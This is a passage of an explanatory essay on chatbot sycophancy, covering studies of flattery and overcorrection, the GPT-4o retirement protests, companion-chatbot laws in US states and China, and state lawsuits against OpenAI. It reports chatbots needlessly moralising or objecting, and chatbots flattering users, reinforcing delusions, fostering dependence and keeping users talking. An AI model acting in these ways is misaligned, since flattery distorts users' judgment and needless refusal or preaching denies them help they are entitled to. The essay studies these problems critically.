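Training a chatbot to agree less can make it object without good reason. Anthropic found discouraging or moralising replies slightly more common in Sonnet 5, even as sycophancy fell, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT could be "overly cautious or preachy". If the woman had apologised the next morning and asked whether she was right to, an overly critical chatbot might have made her regret it.

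Needless disagreement could distort people's judgment as much as needless agreement does. In the live chats by Cheng and colleagues, for example, the disapproving model may have left some blameless users too ready to apologise. Developers therefore need to test for both errors. The eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues examined in September 2026 all changed their answers when a user offered good evidence, so stubbornness doesn't yet seem to be a common fault.

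Some people know that a chatbot is flattering them and like it anyway. Caddy (2026) quotes one of them in the headline *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*. In the Reddit discussions, Noshin and colleagues counted about as much positive feeling towards sycophancy and related behaviour (10.0%) as negative feeling (9.5%). The count relied on a list of emotional words, so it can't distinguish enjoyment of flattery from gratitude for warranted sympathy.

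The users' own accounts are more informative. Some who had been through trauma or had nobody to talk to said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through a crisis. A few credited it with saving their lives. Their Reddit posts can't confirm these effects, and some users on the same forum felt addicted to the praise. One gave up on a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from flattery. But removing all validation would deprive people who have few other sources of it. Noshin and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the user's situation instead.

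### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how attached some users were to GPT-4o when it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and acknowledged that some preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Since several hundred million people use ChatGPT, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand.

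The protesters called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (#keep4o movement, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of the model before it disappeared.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the most committed users felt but not how common those feelings were.

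A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. The most common theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Experiences with GPT-4o itself came second at 14.9%. Longer notice and a say in the timing might therefore have reduced the anger, even if OpenAI had still withdrawn the model.

Many users complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. The study ran each conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

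| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini did not differ significantly in empathy scores. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising danger, most clearly when a minor disclosed self-harm. Early in that conversation, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserved for professionals. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

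Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't ask any users. They also used a judge from their own company, tested the smallest GPT-5 model, and reached all three models through the API rather than the ChatGPT website. People who had talked to GPT-4o for a year may also have missed its familiar manner, which an empathy score wouldn't capture. The study does suggest that a developer can improve a model's response to a crisis without making its replies read as less empathetic.

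It is fair to call a company paternalistic when it removes comfort from adults who want it, but correcting a biased verdict restricts users much less. The chatbot can still tell the woman that it hurts to be forgotten, and she can still ignore its advice to apologise. A developer who keeps the sympathy and changes the verdict would avoid much of the loss that the protesters described. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth made models less accurate, so the developer would have to check that the chatbot could stay sympathetic without giving biased verdicts.

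### Laws on companion chatbots

Governments have begun to regulate how chatbots talk to people, though most of the American laws focus on crises. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* compares China's national rule with the laws of four US states.

| Rule | Limits on ordinary style | Duties in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | None | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users to crisis services |
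| New York, S3008C | None | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| Washington, HB 2225 (from January 2027) | For minors, no excessive praise, prompts to return or simulated distress | Address suicide and self-harm |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (from January 2027) | For minors, no manipulative tactics such as simulated abandonment | Address suicide and self-harm |
| China's interim measures | For all ages, no excessive catering to users or inducing dependence | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

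California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). The law excludes customer service bots and some game characters. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it may cover general assistants as well as companion apps. Individuals can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

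California and New York also require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, though California requires this only where a reasonable person might be misled. Disclosure protects people from deception but probably won't protect their judgment, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies swayed people about equally whether or not they believed an AI had written them.

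California's break reminders come every three hours and only for users known to be minors, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). No participant in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged as much as half an hour of use a day.

Washington State's *ESHB 2225* comes closest to regulating flattery. It lists "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" among the techniques that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a minor. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* objects that such standards are too subjective. The objection has some merit, since even trained graders disagree about what counts as sycophancy. A company might also argue that its chatbot's praise emerged from training and was not "designed." And a chatbot could comply fully with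 the law and still take a teenager's side in every quarrel.

China's rule, which took effect on 15 July 2026, is broader. It prohibits "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependence and damaging users' real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). When a user asks to leave, the service must not keep them talking, which would rule out the guilt-laden farewells that some companion apps use. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. The rule also requires reminders after every two hours of continuous use. Just Security reports that these apply to everyone, while Latham & Watkins describes them as required for users who show signs of dependence.

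Fines reach only 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, but regulators can order a company to stop offering the service. Companies must also submit safety assessments before launch. Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category in those assessments, so a company could pass without measuring it.

The rule against excessive catering exempts work assistants, question-answering tools and other services without ongoing emotional interaction. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest chatbot apps, responded by closing the personas that users had built, with ten days' notice. They left their general assistants, including their ordinary agreement with users, unchanged. Some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

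### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are under way, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the new cases followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

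The states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) adds that the suits allege that ChatGPT fosters dangerous emotional dependence and that OpenAI misled parents.

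These claims attribute severe harm to ordinary style. The part about style has some support, since OpenAI linked user feedback to the sycophancy of its April 2025 update, though sycophancy that arises by accident in training is not deliberate design. The connection to severe harm is harder to prove. The chat logs of delusional spirals show extensive validation but have no comparison group, and the randomised trials enrolled adults and found mostly small effects. Still, a state may not need to prove in court that validation harms the average user if it can show that OpenAI misrepresented the product's safety or that ChatGPT contributed to particular injuries.

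OpenAI answered that its age-specific protections lead the industry and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for younger users. Parental controls and break reminders may help some teenagers, but they don't affect how readily ChatGPT takes an adult's side.
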